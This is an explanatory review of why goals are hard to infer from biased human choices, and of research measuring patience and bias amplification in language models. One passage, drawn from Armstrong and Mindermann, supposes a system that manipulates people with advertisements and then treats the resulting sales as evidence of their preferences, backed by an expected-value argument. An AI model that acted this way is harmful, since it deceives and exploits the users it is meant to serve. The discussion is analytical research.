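Ratings, clicks and purchases are proxies for what people want, but when people choose shortsightedly, the data reflect their shortsightedness as well as their goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to study how much a learning program can infer from such data. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and inferring the reward that best explains it.

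To do this, a program needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how people get from their goals to their actions. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most programs assume that people do what is best for them apart from random slips. A common version makes the probability of an action proportional to

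e^(αU)

where U is the value the person expects from the action and α is their reliability. Someone with an α of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very large α almost always picks the best option. The program goes through many candidate goals, calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each, and favours the goals that make them most probable.

Random mistakes cancel out over many observations, but biases don't. A person who wants to quit smoking may still smoke every day. A program that assumes people's mistakes are random will correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, but wrongly infer that they want to keep smoking.

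### The walker and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for biases. In their example, a walker in a small town sets off on the shortest path to a vegetarian café, comes to the farther of two branches of a doughnut shop, and goes in.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose that a doughnut is worth 10 to the walker and a meal at the café is worth 20, and that each value is divided by 1 + D when the food is D blocks away. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 blocks from the start, the farther one 5, and the café 7. At the start, the café is worth 20/8 = 2.5 and the doughnut shops are worth 2 and about 1.7, so the walker heads for the café. At the door of the farther doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, two blocks away, is worth about 6.7, so the walker stops for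 a doughnut.

The route is informative because a walker who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop. Evans and colleagues call this walker naive, since the walker planned without foreseeing the change of mind. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes would foresee the temptation. If an 8-block route to the café avoided the doughnut shops, it would be worth 20/9, or about 2.2, and the sophisticated walker would take it.

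They then showed their program three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café by the longer route. A program that assumed the person was rational apart from random slips concluded that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as a slip. The program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. When Evans and colleagues lowered the assumed rate of random slips, that probability rose.

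They also showed the walks to 50 people, 54% of whom thought that the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In another experiment, which gave no background on the walker, people preferred other explanations to temptation, such as that the walker didn't know there was a nearer doughnut shop. Allowing for bias can reverse the conclusion about what the walker prefers, but three walks are too few to make the new conclusion secure, and it was checked only against other people's guesses.

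### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

The program could consider temptation only because its designers had put hyperbolic discounting on its list of possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn without any such list. They represent a person as a pair. The reward R is what the person wants, and the planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including every bias. The person's behaviour is then

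π = p(R)

and the program has to work out both p and R from π. They assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even so, it has one equation and two unknowns. For any reward at all, some planner turns that reward into the observed behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out, and show that this preference doesn't help. Three absurd accounts of the walker are all very short:

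- The walker wants nothing and follows this route regardless.
- The walker wants exactly what happened at each step, including the turn into the doughnut shop.
- The walker hates every step and always does the most hated thing available.

Each of the three accounts is a description of the behaviour plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it produces, so all three are about as short as possible.

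Reversing the goal also makes the explanation hardly any longer. In the sensible account, the walker wants to eat well but gives in to temptation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner gives a walker who wants to avoid eating well and is bad at getting what they want. The two minus signs cancel, so this walker takes exactly the same route.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number raises the price people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture, with evidence but no proof. An explanation's length depends on the computer language it is written in, and someone could invent a language that makes the sensible account the shortest. The two researchers exclude such languages as unreasonable,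 but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

People still regularly judge each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that someone who complains about an outcome probably didn't want it. A program needs some assumptions of this kind before it can infer people's goals, and observing more behaviour can't replace them.

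### When the program knows how the person discounts

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a person's goals can still be ambiguous in a way that matters even when the program has the right assumption about bias, including the exact discount curve.

Skalse and Abate use the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising one step later has a value of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a value of 30. The person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. A sophisticated person would foresee this and never join, while a resolute person would join and exercise as planned.

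A second person might enjoy owning a gym membership (worth 1), slightly dislike exercise (−1) and get no benefit from it. This person also joins and goes home. At the start, joining beats staying away by 1 for both people, and at the gym, going home beats exercising by 1 for both. Even if they make random slips, they will slip equally often, so we can't distinguish them by watching them at this gym, however long we watch. But they need different advice. Without discounting, the first person gains 13 by joining and exercising, while the second does best to keep the membership and stay at home.

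The theorem generalizes this to almost any setting where choices affect what happens next. Whatever a person's real goals are, some other set of goals would produce the same behaviour, but the two sets would lead to different behaviour if the person discounted the first step of delay differently. So a program that knows exactly how impatient people are still can't reliably work out what they would choose if they were more patient, which is a large part of what it would need to know to serve their considered preferences.

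The theorem covers observing a person in only one environment, so observing them in several might reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues had already shown that it does for people who discount exponentially, and the gym example suggests why it could help here too. If both people are offered, a day ahead, a binding contract to exercise tomorrow, the first values it at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and signs, while the second values it at −1/2 and refuses. But this method works only because the program is given the discount curve. More environments would not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, since their program is already given what the person would do in every environment.

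### A platform that learns from engagement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider what happens when a system acts on mistaken inferences. They begin with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host notices and refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping somebody would take it away.

Their mathematical version is a platform that shows a user one item after another. The user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. The thoughtful side gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and gives up W, the value of spending the time elsewhere. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, and a hooked user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's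 moreishness. On average, the number of items viewed in a visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the user's net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula comes from items the user views after the thoughtful side has lost interest. They add to the length of the visit and subtract from the benefit. If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
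|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, as the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that adjusts moreishness to get the longest visits will set it at 0.8, where the user gets nothing out of visiting. Above 0.8, a user who had been viewing more and more suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, visits are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them.

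The platform in this example aims only to make users happy, and it takes long visits as a sign that they are, which is sometimes correct. If the content has no moreishness but holds the thoughtful side's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, visits grow from 2 items to 4 and the benefit doubles to 8. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell this improvement from the harmful change. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good guide if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Engagement can also mislead without any impulsiveness, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

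In this account, the user never does worse than they would by staying away, because their thoughtful side correctly predicts how a visit will go and refuses a bad one. People who misjudge their own self-control have less protection, as do people who come across the content in a message from a friend. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This assumption is easy to accept when the choice is whether to eat crisps, but harder when a person's thoughtful side disapproves of all leisure.

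Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that algorithms built on behavioural data inherit the biases of the people who supplied the data. Their platform has no impulses of its own, so it inherits these biases in an unusual way, by learning which content triggers the user's impulses and supplying more of it. In the table, the share of a visit that the user doesn't want rises from zero to four items out of six, although the user's psychology hasn't changed. The platform therefore amplifies the effects of the biases, but the size of the increase follows from numbers chosen for illustration, and the size on real platforms has to be measured.

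Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme risk, in which a system changes the choices that it learns from. For example, a system might show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that they love the product. A system can favor manipulation even when it assigns a low probability to people really wanting the result. Suppose that serving a person's ordinary goals is worth 10, while manipulating the person into pursuing something very easy to provide is worth 2,000 if the person really wants it and nothing otherwise. If the system assigns a 1% probability to the person really wanting it, manipulation has an expected value of 20, so a system that maximizes expected value will manipulate.

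### Evidence that narrows the gap

The simplest way to learn what people want is to ask them. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform can use a small survey to interpret its click data. At a moreishness of 0.8, users would report wanting about two items and viewing six, and the difference would reveal the problem. Satisfaction that falls as visits get longer is another warning sign. A platform could also count how many people come back, or suggest a break during a visit. Users who are still interested will carry on after the break, while those who were only hooked will tend to leave.

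What people say they value is also flawed evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that even the order of the questions changes how people describe their values. Some people also report the preferences they think they ought to have. Surveys are most useful when their errors differ from those in people's behaviour, because comparing the two can then reveal errors in each.

A second reply is that reasonable assumptions about people's biases are enough to infer their goals approximately. Skalse and Abate report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors about people's goals, and a better model led to smaller ones. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data instead of writing it by hand, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any behavioural model will ever be free of error,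 so they think it is important to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong goals or very wrong ones. The impossibility theorem doesn't answer this question, because it concerns programs that assume nothing about bias.

Evidence of how a person reached a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These calculations differ, so somebody who could see which one Alice performed would know what she wanted. They would first have to know which part of the calculation represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, which is hard to determine in a computer program and far harder in a human brain.

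### What the theorems imply for language models

Developers don't train language models by inverse reinforcement learning, and in pretraining a model can predict text without separating people's goals from their biases. It could predict that the walker will stop for a doughnut without inferring what the walker wanted. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that, for imitation, the inferred goals needn't be the true ones as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour. Using the model to advise the walker is harder, because a correct prediction of where people eat doesn't establish where they should eat.

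Training on human feedback fits the theory more closely. The network that predicts ratings learns from people's choices between answers, and developers commonly treat the raters' errors as random. If the same feature tempts most raters, the network will score answers higher for having it. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the theorems concern the information that choices contain, however it is extracted. But Skalse and Abate's proofs are about people taking sequences of actions in simplified worlds where every episode must end, so applying them to raters is an analogy.

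Language models also learn from much more than choices, because people write about their regrets, resolutions and plans, and about other people's foolishness. Strictly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers this writing too, because writing is behaviour. A person whose diary says "I wish I hadn't stopped for that doughnut" could be someone who always writes the opposite of what they feel. Ruling that out takes an assumption, but nearly everybody makes it, and a model trained on human writing learns to interpret diaries as people do. The theorem is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a language model than for a program given only the walker's route.

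Choices remain difficult to interpret when people disagree about them, such as whether the walker had a lapse or sensibly changed their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person's view of what is rational can change during an experiment. On such questions a model will reproduce some mixture of the opinions in its training text and among its raters. The theorems don't determine whether that mixture favours patience or impatience, or whether a model will be more impatient than the people it learned from, so researchers have to test the models to find out.

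## Tests of patience in language models

Researchers usually measure a person's patience by offering a choice between less money now and more money later. Someone choosing between $40 today and $55 in 60 days will find the two equally good if k, the measure of impatience in the hyperbolic formula, is 0.00625. People who wait have a lower k, and people who take the $40 have a higher one. A questionnaire includes many such choices, each with a different break-even point, and the person's estimated k is the value that fits the most answers.

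Language models can answer the same questions, but the published results don't even agree on whether models are more patient than people or less.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as survey participants

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told two OpenAI models to answer as survey participants choosing between two payments in tokens. One was always 1,000 tokens in a month. The other was larger and came one month to three years later. The researchers set its size using annual interest rates of 5% to 200%. At 100%, for example, waiting an extra year turned 1,000 tokens into 2,000. They asked in 22 languages and swapped the order of the options half the time, because these models tend to favour whichever comes first.

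GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. Its choices did depend on the amounts when both payments arrived on the same date, so it apparently compared the dates first and considered the amounts only if the dates were equal. None of the usual discounting formulas can describe this behavior, because in all of them a large enough reward is worth waiting for.

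GPT-4 responded to the interest rate but waited only 16% of the time. Goli and Singh estimated its discount rate at roughly 170% to 220% a year, depending on the language. At 200%, 1,000 tokens a year from now are worth 333 today. The studies of people they used for comparison all found rates below 100%. For dollar payments in English, GPT-4's rate fell to 119%, but comparable studies of people found rates of 4% to 30%. When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it waited 34.5% of the time, and its estimated rate fell to between about 120% and 150%.

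One finding bears on the source of GPT-4's impatience. Some researchers have found that people save and plan more if their language can describe the future in the present tense, as German and Mandarin can. GPT-4 was also slightly more patient in those languages, as one would expect if it had absorbed its attitude to time from text. But languages also differ in how much training text they supply and in who wrote it, and the ranking of the languages changed considerably when GPT-4 explained its reasoning first. GPT-4 waited 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian, and verb tense probably doesn't explain much of that difference.

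### More patient than which people?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They used a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Kirby and colleagues had earlier given it to heroin patients, who had a discount rate (k) of 0.025, and to a control group, who had a k of 0.013. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored much lower, at 0.0025 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.0016 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A Gemini model and a Claude model also scored 0.0016.

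By this measure the models were five to eight times as patient as the control group. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as heroin users, k rose by a factor of about 1.6, not far from the twofold difference between real heroin users and the control group. But even in that role, the models were more patient than Kirby's control group.

The contradiction with Goli and Singh looks smaller when all the figures are applied to the same offer. The table shows what $55 in 60 days is worth today, calculated with either the hyperbolic formula or an annual rate.

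| Chooser | Measured impatience | Value today of $55 in 60 days | Choice if offered $40 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby's control group | k = 0.013 | $30.90 | Takes the $40 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | k = 0.0025 | $47.83 | Waits |
| GPT-4, asked in dollars | 119% a year | $48.36 | Waits |
| People in the dollar studies, upper end | 30% a year | $52.68 | Waits |

A typical member of Kirby's control group takes the $40, while the Qwen model and GPT-4 both wait for the $55 and place almost the same value on it. The two groups of people differ far more than the two models do. The GPT-4 figure is a rough conversion, since Goli and Singh estimated its rate from larger amounts and longer delays, but the comparison suggests that the disagreement is mostly about which people to compare the models with.

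The groups of people could differ for several reasons. Kirby's questions involve tens of dollars, and *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. People are also especially impatient about money they can have today. Kirby's questions always offer money today, whereas Goli and Singh avoid this effect by putting even the sooner payment a month away.

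Testing whether AI amplifies human impatience requires measuring human impatience, and the answer depends on which people are measured. GPT-4 is more impatient than the people in the dollar studies but much less impatient than Kirby's control group. Neither group is obviously the one whose words and ratings trained it.

### The same model with different sums

Each question in a questionnaire offers a single fixed later payment. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched from taking the money now to waiting.

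The smaller Qwen model switched in 26 of the 27 questions, and the median k at the switching points was 0.018. That is seven times its questionnaire k and higher than the human control group's. With a k of 0.018, $55 in 60 days is worth $26.44, so the model now takes the $40, although it waits according to the questionnaire. Its k for individual questions went as high as 0.657, which would make the $55 worth $1.36. The larger Qwen model switched in only 8 of the questions.

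The smaller Qwen model became less patient when it explained its reasoning before choosing, although doing so had made GPT-4 more patient. It chose $31 today over $85 in a week, citing inflation and missed opportunities, and still chose the $31 when the later amount was $620. No plausible rate of inflation could justify that choice, and the model seems to have repeated a stock phrase from personal finance where it didn't apply.

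Sometimes a model's explanation didn't match its answer. In the role of a heroin user, the smaller model chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but waited when the later payment was $925. Its explanations were nearly identical, and both gave reasons for taking the money now. The larger model, in the same role, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control.

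Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack the stable preferences that people have. If so, a single k describes them badly. The figure of 0.0025 fairly summarizes the model's answers to one set of 27 questions, but it doesn't predict its answer to a similar question with a different sum. However, the researchers ran this search on only two small models, and Kirby's participants never faced it, so the human consistency figures come from an easier test.

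### Newer models and a stated deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which varied the order of the options, the labels, the setting and the deadline by which the money had to be useful.

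With no deadline, the two frontier models mostly chose to wait for the ten-year payment. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 waited more often for larger rewards, choosing $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and the two larger sums in every case. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 over the extra nine and a half years takes a return of about 18% a year, and turning it into $300,000 takes about 33%, so GPT-5.4's break-even rate seems to be around 20% a year. GPT-4's rate in the earlier dollar test was 119%, and the human range was 4% to 30%. The sums and delays are very different, but these answers don't suggest that either frontier model is more impatient than people.

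Other models had no real preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when the six-month payment came first in the question, and 17% when it came second. It mostly chose whichever option came second. Testing only one order would have made it look either very patient or very impatient, and averaging the two would have made it look balanced.

If the money has to be useful within a deadline of one, two or five years, a payment in ten years is worthless, however patient the chooser. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model nevertheless chose the ten-year payment 82% of the time when the deadline was two years away. That choice would score very well on a test of patience, but here it is a planning mistake. A later version of the same size, which Alibaba had trained differently after pretraining, was right about half the time because it almost always picked whichever option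 was listed first. Most open models of this size or smaller scored below 50%. Only the leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models, were reliable, choosing correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models decided whether to wait for the larger payment using a crude rule that treats anything under ten years as short-term, because the models almost never waited when the deadline was five years away and almost always waited when it was ten. But correct reasoning would produce the same jump, since the larger payment arrives in exactly ten years and the test included no deadline between five and ten. A test with the larger payment in year eight and a nine-year deadline would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence for a crude rule is better for the smaller Claude models, whose answers began to depend on the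 order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

The improvement from small models to large ones fits the earlier suspicion that poor planning comes from a lack of competence and becomes less common as models improve. It is much weaker evidence about human influence, because people don't typically make the mistake of choosing a payment that arrives eight years too late.

### A textbook question about tomorrow

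Human impatience depends on how near a reward is, so people can reverse their preferences as a date approaches. To test models for this, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked them to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Many people take the $100 in the first case and the $110 in the second, though the extra wait is one day in both.

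Each model answered 100 times. GPT-4 was consistent every time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their preferences every time, as people do, and Llama 3 70B reversed 93 times. GPT-4's consistency fits its steep discount rate in Goli and Singh's experiment, since someone who discounts steeply but at a constant rate never reverses.

The reversals are harder to explain as impatience. Under the hyperbolic formula, taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow requires a k above 0.1, nearly eight times the k of Kirby's control group. The Claude model that took Kirby's questionnaire had a k of 0.0016, which makes $110 tomorrow worth $109.82 today. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, but such a large difference between versions is implausible.

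A simpler possible explanation is that the model is repeating the answer that usually follows this question in writing about time preference. Bini and colleagues took the question from a well-known 2002 review of research on the subject, which uses it as an example of hyperbolic discounting. The reversal would then come from human descriptions of impatience rather than from impatient people, and the model might never reverse its preference on a question it didn't recognise. Researchers could check by changing the sums, dates and setting until the question no longer resembles the textbook one.

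This was one of sixteen questions that Bini and colleagues put to twelve models released from 2022 to 2024. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, more advanced models were more often rational.

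Only one of the six preference questions was about time, so this pattern doesn't show that better models become more shortsighted, though it is sometimes read that way. The other questions were about risk, uncertainty and the way a choice is presented. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback training makes preferences more human, while more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after the training, which they didn't do. They also didn't test any model from 2025 or 2026, but the more recent models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' investment question mostly chose the long term.

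Shortsightedness also depends on beliefs about the future. Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of 40 past values of a quantity that tends to drift back to its average, and asked for forecasts. People typically expect an unusual value to last longer than it will. Large models such as GPT-4 forecast the next value well, but made the same mistake as people when forecasting five steps ahead.

Suppose that sales are 50 above normal and that 40% of any surplus carries over to the next year. After five years the surplus should be about 0.5, but a forecaster who thinks that 70% carries over will expect 8.4. An adviser that makes this mistake could recommend building a factory for demand that will have faded, even if it cares equally about every year. The financial questions about patience would not reveal this error, because they state how much money will arrive and when.

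### Changing a model's patience

A developer may be able to correct a model's impatience with an instruction if it depends on the prompt, but has to retrain the model if the impatience is a fixed trait. Mazyaki and colleagues tested whether it depends on the prompt by giving twelve models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then asked for the number of the question at which it would first choose the later payment.

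The answers correspond to discount factors from 0.62 for the least patient to 0.95 for the most patient. A model that followed both instructions perfectly would therefore have two discount factors 0.33 apart. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that gap. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 always gave the same answer, whatever the instruction.

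The two models that followed the instructions were built to reason at length before answering. They also adjusted their choices sensibly, choosing later payments when told they were a finance minister and earlier ones when told they were living through a disaster. No model changed its answers much when told it was in Iran, Europe or the United States.

A model can fail to follow the instruction without preferring the present. The task requires it to work through eight questions and reply with one number, so a weaker model may have lost track. That would explain the scattered answers of GPT-4o and the smallest Llama model. Whatever the reason, an assistant like this may not take the long view when a user asks it to.

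Bini and colleagues tried a more general instruction, telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximize expected utility. Averaged over all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 on the belief questions. Telling models to act as a real-world retail investor lowered that share on the preference questions by 3.9 points. These effects are small, given that the larger models gave human-like answers to at least half the preference questions.

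More detailed help did not work better. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. Adding instead a summary of the best-known research on human errors about risk, with a warning not to make those errors, lowered rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like answers by about 20. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. Another possibility is that describing how people choose prompts the models to choose the same way, despite the warning. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt that explaining human shortsightedness in an assistant's instructions will make its advice more farsighted.

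Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a model's patience without giving it any instructions. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. They trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether the text favoured the short or the long term. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model they studied most closely, the classifier was right 99% of the time at the best layer. The classifier also gave them a direction, a pattern of changes to the activations that corresponds to moving from a short-term to a long-term focus. They added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model was running, a technique called steering.

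At the most effective setting, steering raised the odds that the model favoured the long-term continuation over the short-term one from about 1.2:1 to about 4:1. Steering in the opposite direction made the model favour the short term. Steering also shifted the advice in the model's free-form writing from dealing with emergencies to planning strategy, or the reverse. Stronger steering made its writing worse. The layers where steering worked best were not those where the preference could best be read, so locating a preference in a network doesn't necessarily show where to change it.

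Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model. If it holds for larger ones, developers could adjust a model's time preference without finding and removing its cause. But steering would not fix poor planning. The same Qwen model failed the deadline test by picking the option that came first, and steering it toward the long term would presumably have made it choose the useless payment more often.

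### Where a human-looking curve could come from

None of these experiments varied only the training data, so they can't show that a model inherited its attitude to time. But their results make some explanations more likely than others.

A model whose choices fit a hyperbola may not have learned that pattern from people, because the hyperbolic formula is also the formula for simple interest. Money that earns simple interest at a rate of k a day grows from V to A = V(1 + kD) after D days, so V = A/(1 + kD). A model that requires 5% of the original sum for each day of waiting, ignoring compound interest, will therefore choose exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.05 does, including the preference reversals. Simple interest is easier to calculate than compound interest, so a model that takes arithmetical shortcuts could produce the human pattern by accident. One way to check is to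 train a small model on arithmetic alone, with no record of people's choices, and see whether its choices resemble theirs.

When the larger Qwen model played a heroin user, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions, and its stated reason was that delaying gratification would help with recovery. Real heroin patients were more impatient than other people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model drew on writing about addiction recovery, which praises self-control. Something similar could happen with money in general, since people spend impulsively but write a great deal of advice about saving. A model that learns from this advice could end up more patient than the people who wrote it, because it would inherit their standards rather than their conduct. This is only a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is one small model's answers in an artificial role.

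Training after pretraining can also change a model's choices about time. The two versions of the small Qwen model, which differed mainly in what Alibaba did after pretraining, failed the deadline test in different ways. For deadlines of six months or more, the earlier version became steadily more likely to wait as the deadline moved further away. The later version always took the six-month payment when the deadline was six months and always took the ten-year payment when it was ten years or more. For deadlines in between, its choice depended on the order in which the options were listed. This comparison doesn't show whether human ratings caused the difference.

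### What questions about money leave out

A person who takes $40 today over $55 later may need the money for rent or doubt that the $55 will ever come, but a model has no rent to pay and receives no money whichever it chooses. Part of the difference between people and models therefore reflects their circumstances, and a high k in people isn't entirely a flaw for a model to inherit or avoid. A model's patience may likewise reflect only that it loses nothing by waiting.

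A model's stated preference also doesn't show what it would recommend. An assistant that chooses $55 in 60 days for itself might rightly tell a user with an overdue bill to take the $40. A proper test of advice would involve describing a user's particular circumstances to the model and judging whether its recommendation serves what that user would want after reflection. The reasoning models in Mazyaki and colleagues' experiment adjusted to a disaster, which is a start, but none of the models adjusted to where the person lived.

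Test questions about money include the future consequence, its size and its date. Outside a questionnaire, the hard part is often noticing that there is a future consequence. If a town asks whether to replace its water pipes and doesn't mention that they could burst in eight years, a model that never considers this will recommend waiting, however low its discount rate. A model could therefore pass every test of patience and still give shortsighted advice.

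A questionnaire can't show whether a model that prefers $100,000 in ten years also writes code that will be easy to maintain in ten years. A model that works on a program for several hours makes hundreds of small choices between a quick fix and a lasting one, and nobody labels them as choices about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues mention coding agents that cut corners as a sign of the problem they describe, but they tested a single financial task and leave longer, multi-step work to future research.

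## Whether models exaggerate the biases they learn

The tests of patience left it unclear whether models exaggerate human impatience, because the answer depended on which people the researchers compared the models with. For other biases, psychologists have put the same questions to people and models. Drawing on this research, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models amplify human biases, that many of these biases get worse with each generation of models, and that people who work with the models then adopt them. Their examples mostly concern race, gender and errors of reasoning, so even if they are right, their argument applies to shortsightedness only by analogy.

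### How an accurate predictor can exaggerate

Suppose that 70% of the people in a model's training text would put off replacing an old boiler and 30% would replace it now. A model that has learned this perfectly gives "put it off" a probability of 0.7. If the software draws each answer at random according to these probabilities, about 70 users in 100 will be advised to wait, the same share as in the training text. If it always outputs the likelier answer, all 100 will get that advice. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the exaggeration comes from always choosing the likelier answer.

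Most software can do something in between, using a setting called the temperature, T. If there are two possible answers and the likelier one has probability p, the model gives that answer with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

The same formula applies to framing, the tendency to answer differently when only the wording changes. The last column of the table assumes that people choose an option 55% of the time with one wording and 45% with another, a gap of 10 points.

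| Temperature | Users who get the advice to wait (people: 70%) | Gap between the two wordings (people: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 77% | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 99% | 46 points |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100 points |

A small human inconsistency can therefore become a complete reversal in a model. But if people had chosen the option 85% of the time with one wording and 75% with the other, it would be the more likely answer with both, and the gap would disappear at a temperature near 0.

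Always giving the more common answer can also remove a flaw. If only 30% of people would put off the boiler, a model that does this never recommends delay. Such a model amplifies shortsightedness only where the shortsighted answer is the more common one in its training data.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) describes models as tending to repeat the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. In an early study of moral choices, *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives and putting humans before pets, but tended to be more uncompromising about them. Exaggerating a majority view would produce this result, although Takemoto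 didn't test whether that was the cause.

The result may also depend on how the options were labeled. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers to such dilemmas could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

### The same dilemmas for people and models

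The most direct evidence of amplification comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, the four models and 285 people from a representative American sample answered 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

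The models were more altruistic than people about the common good, but in the moral dilemmas they leaned more heavily than people toward doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from one's own action as worse than equal harm from failing to act. The second study, with 474 people, found the same bias. It also found that most of the models were biased toward answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and it also found both biases.

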